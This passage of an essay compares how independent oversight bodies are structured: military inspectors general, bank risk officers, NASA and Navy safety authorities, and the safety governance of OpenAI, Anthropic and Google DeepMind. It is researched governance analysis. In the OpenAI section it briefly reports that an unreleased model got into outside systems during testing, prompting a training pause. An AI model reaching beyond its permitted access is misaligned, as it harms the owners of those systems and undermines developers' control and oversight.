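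A small, badly chosen sample could have misled even an inspector with no loyalties. Deference to Fort Hood's commander does not explain this failure very well, because the IG worked for a different general. But that general was also responsible for the base, so the IG may still have preferred good news.

### The services' answer

The service IGs argued that command IGs are not left to deal with their commander on their own. Smith described the Army's command IGs as responsible to their commander but "responsive to me". A commander cannot close the IG office to avoid scrutiny. A central board decides promotions, although the commander's evaluation presumably influences the board.

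The Air Force has the most specific safeguards. The IG at an air base may not investigate a case in which the local chain of command has a direct or indirect conflict of interest, and must send it to an IG outside the organisation. The base IG also may not formally inspect the base. The Navy sends hotline complaints to an IG one level above the command of the person accused. In the Marine Corps, complaints go into a central system from which a command IG cannot delete them.

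These rules deal reasonably well with a complaint that names the commander. They are less useful when the accused is the commander's trusted deputy, or when a failing programme would embarrass a commander whom nobody has accused. The Air Force's rule on indirect conflicts should cover such cases, but someone, often the command IG, has to notice the conflict first. Over three years the Air Force removed or barred 17 people from IG duties, none for breaching its rules on independence. Either breaches were rare or the Air Force rarely detected them.

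Sending a complaint upwards does not guarantee an investigation either. In 2019 and 2020 the Marine Corps forwarded 11 complaints of reprisal connected with sexual assault or harassment to the Pentagon's statutory IG, which declined to investigate any of them. The head of the higher office may also have a record that raises doubts. Speier ended the hearing by telling Major General Robert Castellvi, the Marine Corps IG, that she did not understand his appointment, because he had been in charge when nine people died in an amphibious vehicle accident.

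The higher levels run out at the Secretary of Defense, who can also rewrite the rules for every military IG below.

### Hegseth's new rules for complaints

In September 2025 the Pentagon's statutory IG was investigating Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for discussing planned air strikes on Signal, a commercial messaging app. On September 30, Hegseth told generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that he was overhauling an IG process that "has been weaponized". According to Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025), he promised an end to frivolous or anonymous complaints, repeat complainants and careers stuck in "legal limbo".

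Hegseth signed a memo on inspectors general the same day. Its text is in *Secretary of War Announced Memorandums* (2025), from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The table compares the memo's main changes with the Army's earlier practice.

| | Earlier Army practice | Hegseth's memo |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | Generally within 30 days | Within seven duty days, after which the IG must close the complaint or investigate |
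| Old complaints | The IG could decline one if the complainant had known of the problem for over a year | The IG must close one made over a year after the event, unless there is compelling new evidence |
| News for the accused | Notice of the investigation and a chance to respond to damaging information | Written updates every 14 days, including the next steps |
| Promotion during an investigation | The Army could delay it | The investigation alone should not affect it, except in "limited circumstances" |

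Hegseth also told the services to keep records on people who repeatedly complain without credible evidence, and reminded everyone that lying to investigators can be a military crime. He suggested using artificial intelligence, with human oversight, to sort complaints and enforce the deadlines.

His concern about careers is fair, since a false allegation can delay an officer's promotion. Faith Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a critic of the memo, told Nextgov that the early assessments and regular updates could help. She objected more to what she saw as an assumption that complaints were false or malicious.

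The seven-day limit matters most for complaints that are hard to check. *Hegseth wants AI used in inspector general investigations* (Nieberg, 2025) quotes Hegseth's earlier definition of credible evidence as "attributable or corroborated information". An anonymous complaint is not attributable, so an IG would have to corroborate it within seven duty days for it to proceed. Former military lawyers thought the definition could hamper investigations that began with anonymous reports. Some officials told Reuters that they knew of no earlier time limit on assessing complaints (*'Assault on oversight'*, 2025), though the Army had its general 30-day target.

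Robert Garcia and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on the House oversight and armed services committees, warned in a letter of 24 November that telling a suspect about the next steps in an investigation would invite retaliation, witness tampering and the destruction of evidence (House Oversight Democrats, 2025). Hegseth's memo excludes deliberations from the updates, but even learning that interviews begin next week could help a commander who wants to pressure witnesses.

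Garcia and Smith also argued that the seven-day deadline conflicted with a rule giving service IGs five working days to notify the Pentagon's IG of allegations against senior officials. That objection is weak, because an office can send the notice on day five and finish its assessment on day seven. Their point about reprisal complaints is stronger, since existing rules allow up to 60 days for the first review. Hegseth did not say what should happen to a complaint that an IG has not checked in time, but he allowed investigations only where there was credible evidence, so the IG would probably have to close it.

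Neither side offered much data on how many complaints are frivolous. The service IGs had told GAO that they investigated under 10% of complaints, which fits Hegseth's view that many complaints go nowhere but also means that the IGs were already screening out most of them. To show the risk of dismissing repeat complainants, Andrew Bakaj of Whistleblower Aid, a legal charity, told Nextgov about a former client who reviewed contracts and had made several disclosures. One of the last helped to prove a fraud worth millions of dollars. A single case cannot show how often that happens. Hegseth's memo requires the services to record what share of complaints they close at intake and how many they substantiate, and publishing those numbers would help to settle the argument.

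### The limits on anonymous complaints

Hegseth promised "no more anonymous complaints" in his speech, but his memo on IGs did not ban them. A separate memo issued the same day banned them for discrimination and harassment, which IGs mostly leave to equal-opportunity offices. It replaced anonymous reports to those offices with confidential ones, in which staff know the complainant's name but should not share it. *Army ends anonymous reporting for harassment complaints* (Nieberg, 2026) reported that the Army had made this change by August 2026.

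Hegseth extended the restrictions to IGs on 6 October 2026. According to *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026), from the local Ohio news site J News Network, he announced in a video that IGs would consider an anonymous complaint only if it alleged fraud, waste or abuse, or if it came with credible and specific evidence of lawbreaking, other serious wrongdoing, or a serious risk to public health or safety. He argued that the old system had let baseless complaints pile up and had dragged commanders into disputes with lawyers and personnel staff. He said the new one would still protect people who report genuine misconduct.

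The exceptions would allow an anonymous tip about a bribe, but probably not one about a captain who assigns weekend duties unfairly, unless IGs read "abuse" to include abuse of authority. Subordinates also have the most reason to stay anonymous when they complain about how a commander treats people. Requiring specific evidence makes it harder to stay anonymous, because if only three people saw an incident, an accurate description of it may identify the complainant.

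An accused commander also has a legitimate grievance, because it is hard to answer an accuser whom nobody can question. The usual remedy is to treat an anonymous complaint as a reason to look for evidence, never as evidence itself. Before the October change, Garcia and Smith argued that IGs depend on anonymous complaints and that forbidding them might violate service members' legal right to contact an IG without restriction.

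Hegseth's September memo did not formally apply to the office that was investigating him. He addressed it to the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force and told them to work with the Pentagon's statutory IG, who received a copy. But more than two months later, Williams told Defense One (2025) that she still could not tell which IGs he meant it to cover. A person deciding whether to report a senior official might be equally unsure.

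### The removals of January 2025

President Trump had removed statutory IGs more directly at the start of his second term, by firing them. Nextgov counted 17 firings in the first few days. Democratic staff on a Senate committee, whose report Garcia and Smith cited, counted 19. Executive Functions puts the total at around 20, without limiting it to January.

Eight of the inspectors general Trump removed sued, including Robert Storch, the Pentagon's IG. In Storch v. Hegseth, District Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the removals had broken the law, because Trump had not given Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. But Reyes refused to reinstate them, because Trump could then send Congress the notice and lawfully remove them a month later. Inspectors general removed without notice may therefore stay out of office even after a court rules their removal unlawful.

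The dismissals also affected IGs who kept their jobs. According to Executive Functions, the administration restricted hiring and funding in IG offices, and career staff feared further cuts if their work displeased it. An August letter from House Oversight Democrats (2025) reported that one office expected to have nearly 16% fewer staff than in 2020. An office in that position can say it dropped an awkward investigation for lack of resources, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that is true.

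### What Trump v. Slaughter settles

The obvious remedy would be a law that lets the President remove an IG only for misconduct or neglect. In Trump v. Slaughter, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court made such a law much harder to defend by striking down a similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President alone, so the President must be free to dismiss officers who exercise it.

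The decision did not directly affect IGs appointed by the President, because they had no such protection. The Court did not rule on whether Congress may require notice of a removal. A future president could argue that even a 30-day wait interferes with the power to dismiss. Congress could reply that a short delay and a written notice leave the decision entirely with the President.

It is also unclear whether an IG exercises the kind of power the Court had in mind. The Federal Trade Commission makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. An IG does none of these things and can recommend changes to an agency but not order them. But IGs can subpoena contractors, and some of their agents can make arrests. The majority declined to define the limits of executive power, so either argument might succeed.

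IGs appointed by their agencies may be more exposed to removal. The Court left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official and whom a department head may appoint. Older decisions allowed Congress to restrict the removal of some of them. The Postal Service's IG, whom its governors can remove only for cause, would be an obvious test case. On the same day as Slaughter, the Court upheld similar protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, but based that exception on the bank's distinct history.

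### Five inspectors under one law

In Executive Functions, Jack Goldsmith compared how several IG offices had behaved during Trump's second term. The same Act covers all of them, so the differences in their behavior must come largely from something other than the statute.

| Who ran the IG office | Background | Subject | What the office did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Stebbins, Defense (acting) | Career official | Hegseth's use of Signal | Completed a critical report |
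| Platte Moring, Defense | Trump appointee, confirmed by the Senate | Strikes on suspected drug boats | Froze a staff proposal for a review |
| Joseph Cuffari, Homeland Security | Trump appointee, confirmed in 2019 | Secretary Kristi Noem's advertising campaign | Investigated and told Congress of obstruction |
| Anthony D'Esposito, Labor | Former Republican congressman, confirmed in December 2025 | Alleged misconduct by Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer | Investigated |
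| William Blier, Justice (acting head) | Career official | Allegedly political dismissals at the FBI | Declined to investigate, partly citing "limited resources" |

Stebbins had the least secure job and the most hostile subject. In April 2025 his office notified Hegseth that it was opening a review, citing its legal right to the people and records it considered necessary (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025). But Hegseth refused to be interviewed and sent written statements instead, so the office had to rely partly on messages published by The Atlantic (Breaking Defense, 2025). By July, Hegseth's chief spokesman was calling the review a "sham" (Flaherty and Martinez, 2025). Stebbins finished it in December and found that the messages had risked harm to the mission, but the spokesman described the report as a "TOTAL exoneration".

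Goldsmith was surprised that Hegseth let the review continue, and suggested two reasons: the affair was too embarrassing to defend, and the request had come jointly from Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Blocking Stebbins would have meant a fight with both parties on the committee that oversees the Pentagon. A third reason is that the messages were already public, so stopping the review would not have hidden them.

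Moring had none of that support when he froze the boat-strike proposal to consult the department's leaders. The Senate had confirmed him, which in theory should make an IG more independent than an acting official, but it had done so in a batch with other nominees, and he had been a political appointee in Trump's first term. Goldsmith saw no sign of bipartisan pressure for the review. The two subjects also differed, since the boat strikes involved military operations, where the Defense Secretary has some legal power to stop an IG.

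Cuffari's case is evidence against the idea that independence is mainly a matter of character. In 2024 a panel of fellow IGs found that he had abused his authority and engaged in substantial misconduct. President Biden took no action against him, and Trump spared him when firing other IGs in January 2025. A year later Cuffari was investigating Noem's $220 million advertising campaign about deportation. On 2 March 2026 he told Congress that Noem's department had "systematically obstructed" his office, and enclosed a letter from the department's general counsel urging him not to discuss the matter with Congress. Members of both parties were angry, and Trump fired Noem over the campaign. Goldsmith suspects that Cuffari succeeded because the White House already wanted her out.

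The same explanation does not obviously fit D'Esposito, whose investigations had led Chavez-DeRemer's chief of staff and deputy chief of staff to resign. Chavez-DeRemer still seemed to be in Trump's favour, and Goldsmith could not explain why the White House had allowed the investigations. As in Cuffari's case, though, the IG was investigating a cabinet secretary, and only the President could fire the IG.

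The background of the person in charge did not reliably predict what the office would do. Career officials ran one office that persisted and another that declined, and the three Trump appointees also differed from one another. Support from someone the suspect did not control better explains what happened. Stebbins had the support of two senators from opposite parties, while Cuffari and D'Esposito had a president who outranked the people they were investigating and at least tolerated their work. The pattern rests on five newsworthy cases, and D'Esposito's case fits only because nobody stopped him.

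The administration has largely followed Congress's 2022 rules on temporary replacements, which have mostly kept loyalists from taking over vacant IG offices. Goldsmith now thinks IG offices may be better off under career officials than under new appointees whom the Senate confirms without much scrutiny.

### Protection inside a private company

Slaughter does not bind a private company, because it concerns the President's powers under the Constitution, and a chief executive has no constitutional right to dismiss staff. An AI developer could therefore give the head of its safety team the protection that Congress may be unable to give an IG. For example, the company could allow only the board to dismiss that person, and only for stated reasons. To avoid the problem in Storch, it would also need a remedy for breaking the rule, such as treating a dismissal without the board's vote as void.

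Job security alone would not get the chief executive to answer questions. Hegseth refused an interview even though the IG had a right of access. A board could require executives to give interviews to the safety team and to explain any refusal to the directors within a few days. It could also make a standing request that the team review the chief executive's decisions about dangerous models. The team would then have the kind of backing that Wicker and Reed gave Stebbins, without having to find a sympathetic director each time.

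The board should also control the rules for complaints. A chief executive who cannot dismiss the safety team might still shorten its deadlines, demand regular updates on its investigations or stop it from accepting anonymous reports. Some of those changes might be sensible, as parts of Hegseth's memo were, but someone who may be the subject of the next complaint should not be able to make them alone. None of this would help much if the directors owed their seats to the chief executive, because the team could then turn only to people the suspect controlled.

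## What do banks, corporate auditors and NASA show about reporting lines?

Many large banks employ a chief risk officer, an executive who looks for losses that could bankrupt the bank and argues with colleagues who want to take more risk. Some of these officers report to the chief executive and others to the board. Researchers can therefore compare similar banks that chose different reporting lines, which they can hardly do with inspectors general.

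### Risk officers in the 2008 crash

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) recorded how American banks were organised in 2006 and measured their shareholders' gains or losses from July 2007 to December 2008. Their sample had 372 banks, but they had details of reporting lines for only 85, because smaller banks rarely published them. Shareholders in the average bank among the 85 lost 26% of their money.

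The table compares two small groups of banks with the rest of the 85, after adjusting for differences such as size, capital and lending. The other 72 banks either had no risk officer or had one who reported to someone else, such as the finance chief.

| Risk officer reports to | Banks | Shareholder return | Return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 to 33 percentage points higher | 7 to 10 points higher |
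| The chief executive | 6 | 28 to 37 percentage points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

These differences are suspiciously large. The reporting line would have to account for a gap of more than 50 percentage points in return between the two groups, in a period when the average loss was 26%. With so few banks, a single collapse could also change a group's average substantially. If one of the six banks in the bottom row had lost everything instead of the average 26%, the group's simple average would have fallen by 12 points.

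The crash cannot have caused the reporting lines, since the banks chose them beforehand. But a cautious bank might let its risk officer report to the board and also avoid bad mortgages, so caution could explain both the reporting line and the bank's returns. To separate the effect of reporting lines from that of caution, Aebi and colleagues would have needed something that changed reporting lines without affecting returns in any other way. They acknowledge that they had no such thing.

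They also found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crash, and by some estimates did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed banks into risks that shareholders liked at the time. Such a board may not want to listen to a risk officer who reports to it. Their estimates also imply that banks with a board risk committee did worse than those without one unless the committee met more than six or seven times a year. The average committee met four times.

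### Pay, rank and the worst days

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli 2012, published in the Journal of Finance in 2013) followed 72 large American banking groups from 1995 to 2010 and scored each group every year on six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the group had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether the committee met more often than most.

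Their main measure of danger, tail risk, was a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days each year. It averaged 4.7%. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between banks, had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year. That would reduce the average fall on a bad day from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. This benefit is modest but much more plausible than a difference of 50 points.

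The larger of the two estimates comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, so a permanently cautious culture cannot explain it. A change in culture still could, because after a scare a bank may take less risk and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes could not explain the whole result, but they consider the two explanations very hard to separate.

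Banks that suffered the worst days during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade, and did not strengthen it any faster. The experience apparently did not persuade them to listen to their risk officers.

In an online appendix, Ellul and Yerramilli added the risk officer's reporting line to the six items as a seventh and obtained similar results. This suggests that the reporting line belongs with the other signs of a strong risk officer, but it does not isolate the reporting line's effect. For an AI developer, the study is better evidence for giving the head of the safety team high rank and pay than for any particular reporting line.

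### When the law required a risk officer

A law that forces banks to change provides a better test, because the banks did not choose the timing. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. This was in effect the same dual reporting that Congress gave inspectors general in 1978.

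*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add a committee or a risk officer with banks that already had them. Both groups were subject to the law's other rules, which should therefore have affected them about equally. It also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

The new committees and officers made no clear difference. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the authors' summary of a later version with data up to 2018, reports 120 variations of the analysis. Risk did not change significantly in 83% of them, was significantly higher in 14%, and was significantly lower in 3%, roughly what chance alone would produce. The 2019 version found that banks became less risky after the law passed, but not because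 of the committees or the risk officers.

This result does not refute the two earlier studies. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could see whether a bank had a risk officer, but not whether that person actually reported to both bosses or whether anyone listened. The banks in question were also the ones that had not wanted a risk officer and appointed one only when the law required it, so they may have been the least likely to use one well.

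Other researchers have also struggled to find a benefit from the office itself. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, as described by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks took on more risk in derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have dealt with a danger allow themselves to take more of it. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that setting up a risk committee did not make a bank safer on average, but argued that it can still be valuable because a bank aims to take the right risks rather than the fewest. The more favourable findings concern what boards do. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks under tighter supervision, linked lower tail risk and better performance to boards that set out how much risk the bank should accept.

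An AI developer could make the same mistake as a bank that appoints a risk officer to satisfy its regulator. Its engineers might take bigger risks because they assume the safety team will catch any problem, even though the team lacks both the rank and the information to do so.

### Auditors who also give advice

Companies have a longer history of combining advice and judgement in internal audit, which checks other departments' work and reports to the board. Internal auditors spend part of their time on assurance, which means telling the board whether a process works. They may also advise the managers who run the process, for example on how to set up controls for a new payment system.

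The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, allows an audit function to both advise on an activity and audit it, under standards that took effect in January 2025. It presumes that auditors are not objective about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, but giving advice does not trigger that presumption. Before the function audits something it has advised on, the head of audit must confirm that the advice does not compromise the function's objectivity, and must choose staff with objectivity in mind. For example, one auditor can advise on a payment system and a colleague can audit it.

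The rule addresses the most obvious danger, people reviewing their own work. It is less useful when an auditor is reluctant to embarrass the colleague who gave the advice, or when the head of audit wants managers to keep asking for the department's help. The head of audit also makes the decision about objectivity, and may be the same person who agreed to give the advice.

A small safety team would find even this rule awkward. Perhaps only three people at an AI developer understand a particular kind of test well enough to advise on it, and those three would also be the best people to judge the results. A 12-month wait would be worse. If the company released a major model every three months, anyone responsible for part of one model's safeguards could not help assess that part for the next four releases.

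### Who paid for safety at NASA

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam, and focused particularly on who employed and funded the safety staff.

After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office independent of its programmes, with a head who reported directly to the Administrator and had direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office and had its head report to the Administrator, but did not give the head that authority. Safety staff at the space centres continued to get most of their funding from the programmes they were checking. GAO warned about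 the funding in 1990, but NASA still had not changed it when Columbia was lost.

A NASA programme's funding affected how much safety work it could "buy" from a centre's safety staff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that programmes therefore sustained "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". Safety engineers could work out who was paying them, so this arrangement could influence them without any threat from a manager.

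One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four safety roles at once across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. He advised the programme on safety and also ran the review that told headquarters whether safety preparations for a launch were adequate, so he was partly assessing his own work. NASA's statutory IG criticised this overlap in a March 2001 audit. The arrangement was still in place two years later, an example of how little a correct finding can achieve when the IG can only recommend changes.

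During Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Shuttle managers refused, which left the engineers to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. They estimated the damage with a computer model, although the foam that had hit the wing was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed for. Safety staff sat in with both the engineers and the managers running the mission but said very little. They also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so even a safety officer willing to object would have had less data than the people on the other side of the argument.

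Money does not explain all of this silence. Engineers at two NASA centres, who were not safety staff, discussed their fears about the foam by email but never sent them to the mission's managers, seemingly because of rank and distance. Foam had also hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and the managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. A well-funded safety office could have come to believe the same.

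The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that system safety engineering, the discipline that studies how a whole vehicle might fail, was so separate from ordinary engineering that it had little effect on the shuttle's design. NASA's safety staff depended on the programme for money but had too little part in its technical work. An AI developer could quite easily create the same combination if its safety team got its computing budget from the head of product and saw models only when they were nearly finished.

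### The Navy's separate authorities

The investigators contrasted NASA with the US Navy's submarine force. The Navy lost the submarine USS Thresher in 1963 and started the SUBSAFE programme two months later to prevent flooding and help submarines recover from it. The Navy limited each submarine's diving depth until it had passed a new certification.

SUBSAFE divides power over safety among three groups. A programme manager builds or maintains submarines and is concerned with cost and schedule. A technical authority owns the safety requirements. A third organisation checks that everyone has followed them. The last two don't depend on the programme manager's budget, and both must agree before the manager can depart from a requirement, for example because a part is late.

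The Navy's technical authority decides what counts as safe enough, and the programme has to comply. Neither kind of inspector general can give such orders. A statutory IG couldn't have this power because it is banned from running programmes, but the Navy has a separate group do the checking.

The Navy's nuclear propulsion organisation, Naval Reactors, uses a similar division, and its director serves for at least eight years. By 2003 it had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. It also expects its leaders to look for dissent. When nobody offers a minority opinion, management has to make the critical case itself.

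No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has ever been lost. (USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been certified.) But the investigators chose these programmes because they had succeeded, so the comparison cannot show whether other organisations with the same structure failed. The Navy's strict training, ample funding and rarely waived requirements may also help explain its record. A similar doubt applies to the investigators' third example, the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial ones, but the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

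### NASA after Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed that NASA adopt a separation of powers, with an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and alone grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Headquarters would also take charge of the shuttle's safety staff and fund them independently. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, explained that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

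NASA listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer before shuttles flew again in July 2005. It later divided that authority among engineering, safety and medical officials, whose funding does not come from the programmes they judge. These officials can take a disagreement as high as the Administrator, who makes the final decision.

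This arrangement was tested publicly in June 2006. NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had dealt with another source of loose foam. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objection but did not fight the decision, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July.

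Two senior officials had therefore said no in writing to the agency's head, a clear change from the silence of 2003, but they could not stop the launch. Griffin knew about the danger, accepted responsibility for it and had a rescue plan, so the episode is probably best seen as the adviser model working well. The investigators had asked for a fully independent authority, which could have refused to certify the launch.

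The shuttle's later safety record is too short to show whether the changes worked. The shuttle lost two crews in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 that followed before it retired in 2011. Even if the risk had stayed the same, NASA would have had about a two in three chance of completing those 22 flights safely.

### A product that changes within months

SUBSAFE is the hardest of these arrangements for an AI developer to copy in full. A submarine serves for decades, and a rule about the quality of a pipe joint stays useful throughout. A test of whether today's model can help someone break into a power company's computers may be too easy for the model released six months later. The technical authority would have to rewrite its requirements for each new model, and its staff could do that only by working closely with the people building it. The Navy separated overseers from builders to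 prevent them from becoming that close.

SUBSAFE's rule about exceptions transfers better to AI because it does not depend on knowing in advance what the requirements should be. Suppose a developer has promised to finish a set of tests before releasing a model, and the tests are two weeks late. Under this rule, the executive in charge of the release could ask for an exception but could not grant it. Because product cycles are short, the rule could be improved by having each exception expire when the next model arrives, so that waivers would not pile up unread as they did at NASA.

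NASA's lesson about money also applies well to AI safety teams, with computing power in place of salaries. A safety team that has to ask the product team for computing time depends on the people it checks, even if the organisation chart shows it as independent. The team would need its own allocation, large enough to repeat an important test without asking permission.

Banks resemble AI developers most closely in how fast their risks can change. A trader can change a bank's exposure in an afternoon, and Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether even a sophisticated risk team might fail to keep up. Their results suggest that a strong team helps a little. But investors reprice a bank's shares every day, and a researcher can study thousands of those days. An AI developer may have no serious accident for years and then a very large one, so its board would find it much harder to tell a good safety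 team from a lucky one. Share prices also don't reflect most of the harm that an AI model could do to outsiders.

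## Where do AI developers' safety functions sit between the two models?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the people who assess a model's dangers mostly advise executives, who normally decide whether to release the model, much as an Army commander decides what to do about an IG's report. The companies differ more in who oversees those executives and in how much outsiders can see.

### OpenAI

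OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a working group of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, just as a general can approve or reject a command IG's findings. The chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, sets no conditions for removing the head of preparedness.

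The Safety and Security Committee is a separate body of directors. OpenAI (2025) said it oversaw major releases and could delay one over safety concerns. Altman, the chief executive, was a member when OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, so he was helping to oversee himself. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, became its chair. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, who had reviewed OpenAI's new corporate structure, announced that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

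On paper, these directors have more power than any IG, because no IG can stop an agency from acting. But they work part-time and depend on what others tell them. A statutory IG has to tell Congress about serious problems, while OpenAI relies more on the committee's right to demand reports from the company's leadership. Directors can demand a report only on something they already suspect.

The safety staff do not control their own rules either. The advisory group and the head of preparedness can propose changes to the 2026 framework, but OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process and decide which changes the company needs. Material changes go to the directors' committee for oversight. The company may consult outside experts about a release but has not promised to do so every time.

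These arrangements may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model got into outside systems during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause was expensive, and it shows that executives with full control over a decision will sometimes choose caution, though in this case they did so after the accident.

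### Anthropic

Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a share in release decisions. Every three to six months the company writes a risk report on its models. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is good enough and whether any release can go ahead. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree, or who appoints and removes the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

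The officer also implements and interprets the policy, oversees the resources for it and receives reports of violations. Unlike a statutory IG, the officer therefore routinely has to judge their own work. This arrangement puts someone with a formal duty to safety in the room when the company decides, which an auditor does not, but it also means that the officer will have made any decision that turns out badly.

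The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that can choose a majority of its directors, usually find out afterwards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies the one exception. The board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic relies partly on the argument that its models add little to the danger because competitors' models already pose it. Requiring outside consent here is sensible, since every company in a race can make the same argument.

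The trust has been closer to the auditor model since 29 April 2026. On that date, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026), the company let the trust request an external review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewers. Under the policy, the chief executive cannot refuse such a review. Without a request, Anthropic must get a full review only when a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

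Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and to someone other than the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, although Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic also hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. Like IG offices' reviews of each other, these reviews cover procedure rather than results.

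### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's safety bodies are councils of staff from DeepMind and the rest of Google. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google named three councils that might review and approve its response when a model reached a warning level. One was the AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The framework gave no comparable role to the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent. The councils have more authority than a command IG because they can approve plans as well as comment on them, but their members answer to the executives whose products they review.

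| Body | Type | Date of the rules | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Working group | April 2025 | Adviser whose recommendations leaders can reject |
| OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Directors | October 2025 | Neither model: it can halt a release but relies on others for facts |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Employee | July 2026 | Adviser who shares in the decision |
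| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outsiders | April 2026 | Close to an auditor: it can require a review |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Internal councils | February 2025 | Advisers with some power to approve |

### Teams that companies dissolved or moved

An adviser keeps the job only as long as the leader wants the advice. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

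OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for the most advanced AI. He also wanted to publish more freely, and thought it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded a third, much smaller team, which worked on mission alignment, and described the change as routine for a fast-moving company.

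The other two companies, Google and Anthropic, have also reorganized or lost safety staff, though neither has had a break-up of the same kind. In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved its responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind to bring them closer to the engineers who build the models. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of having seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

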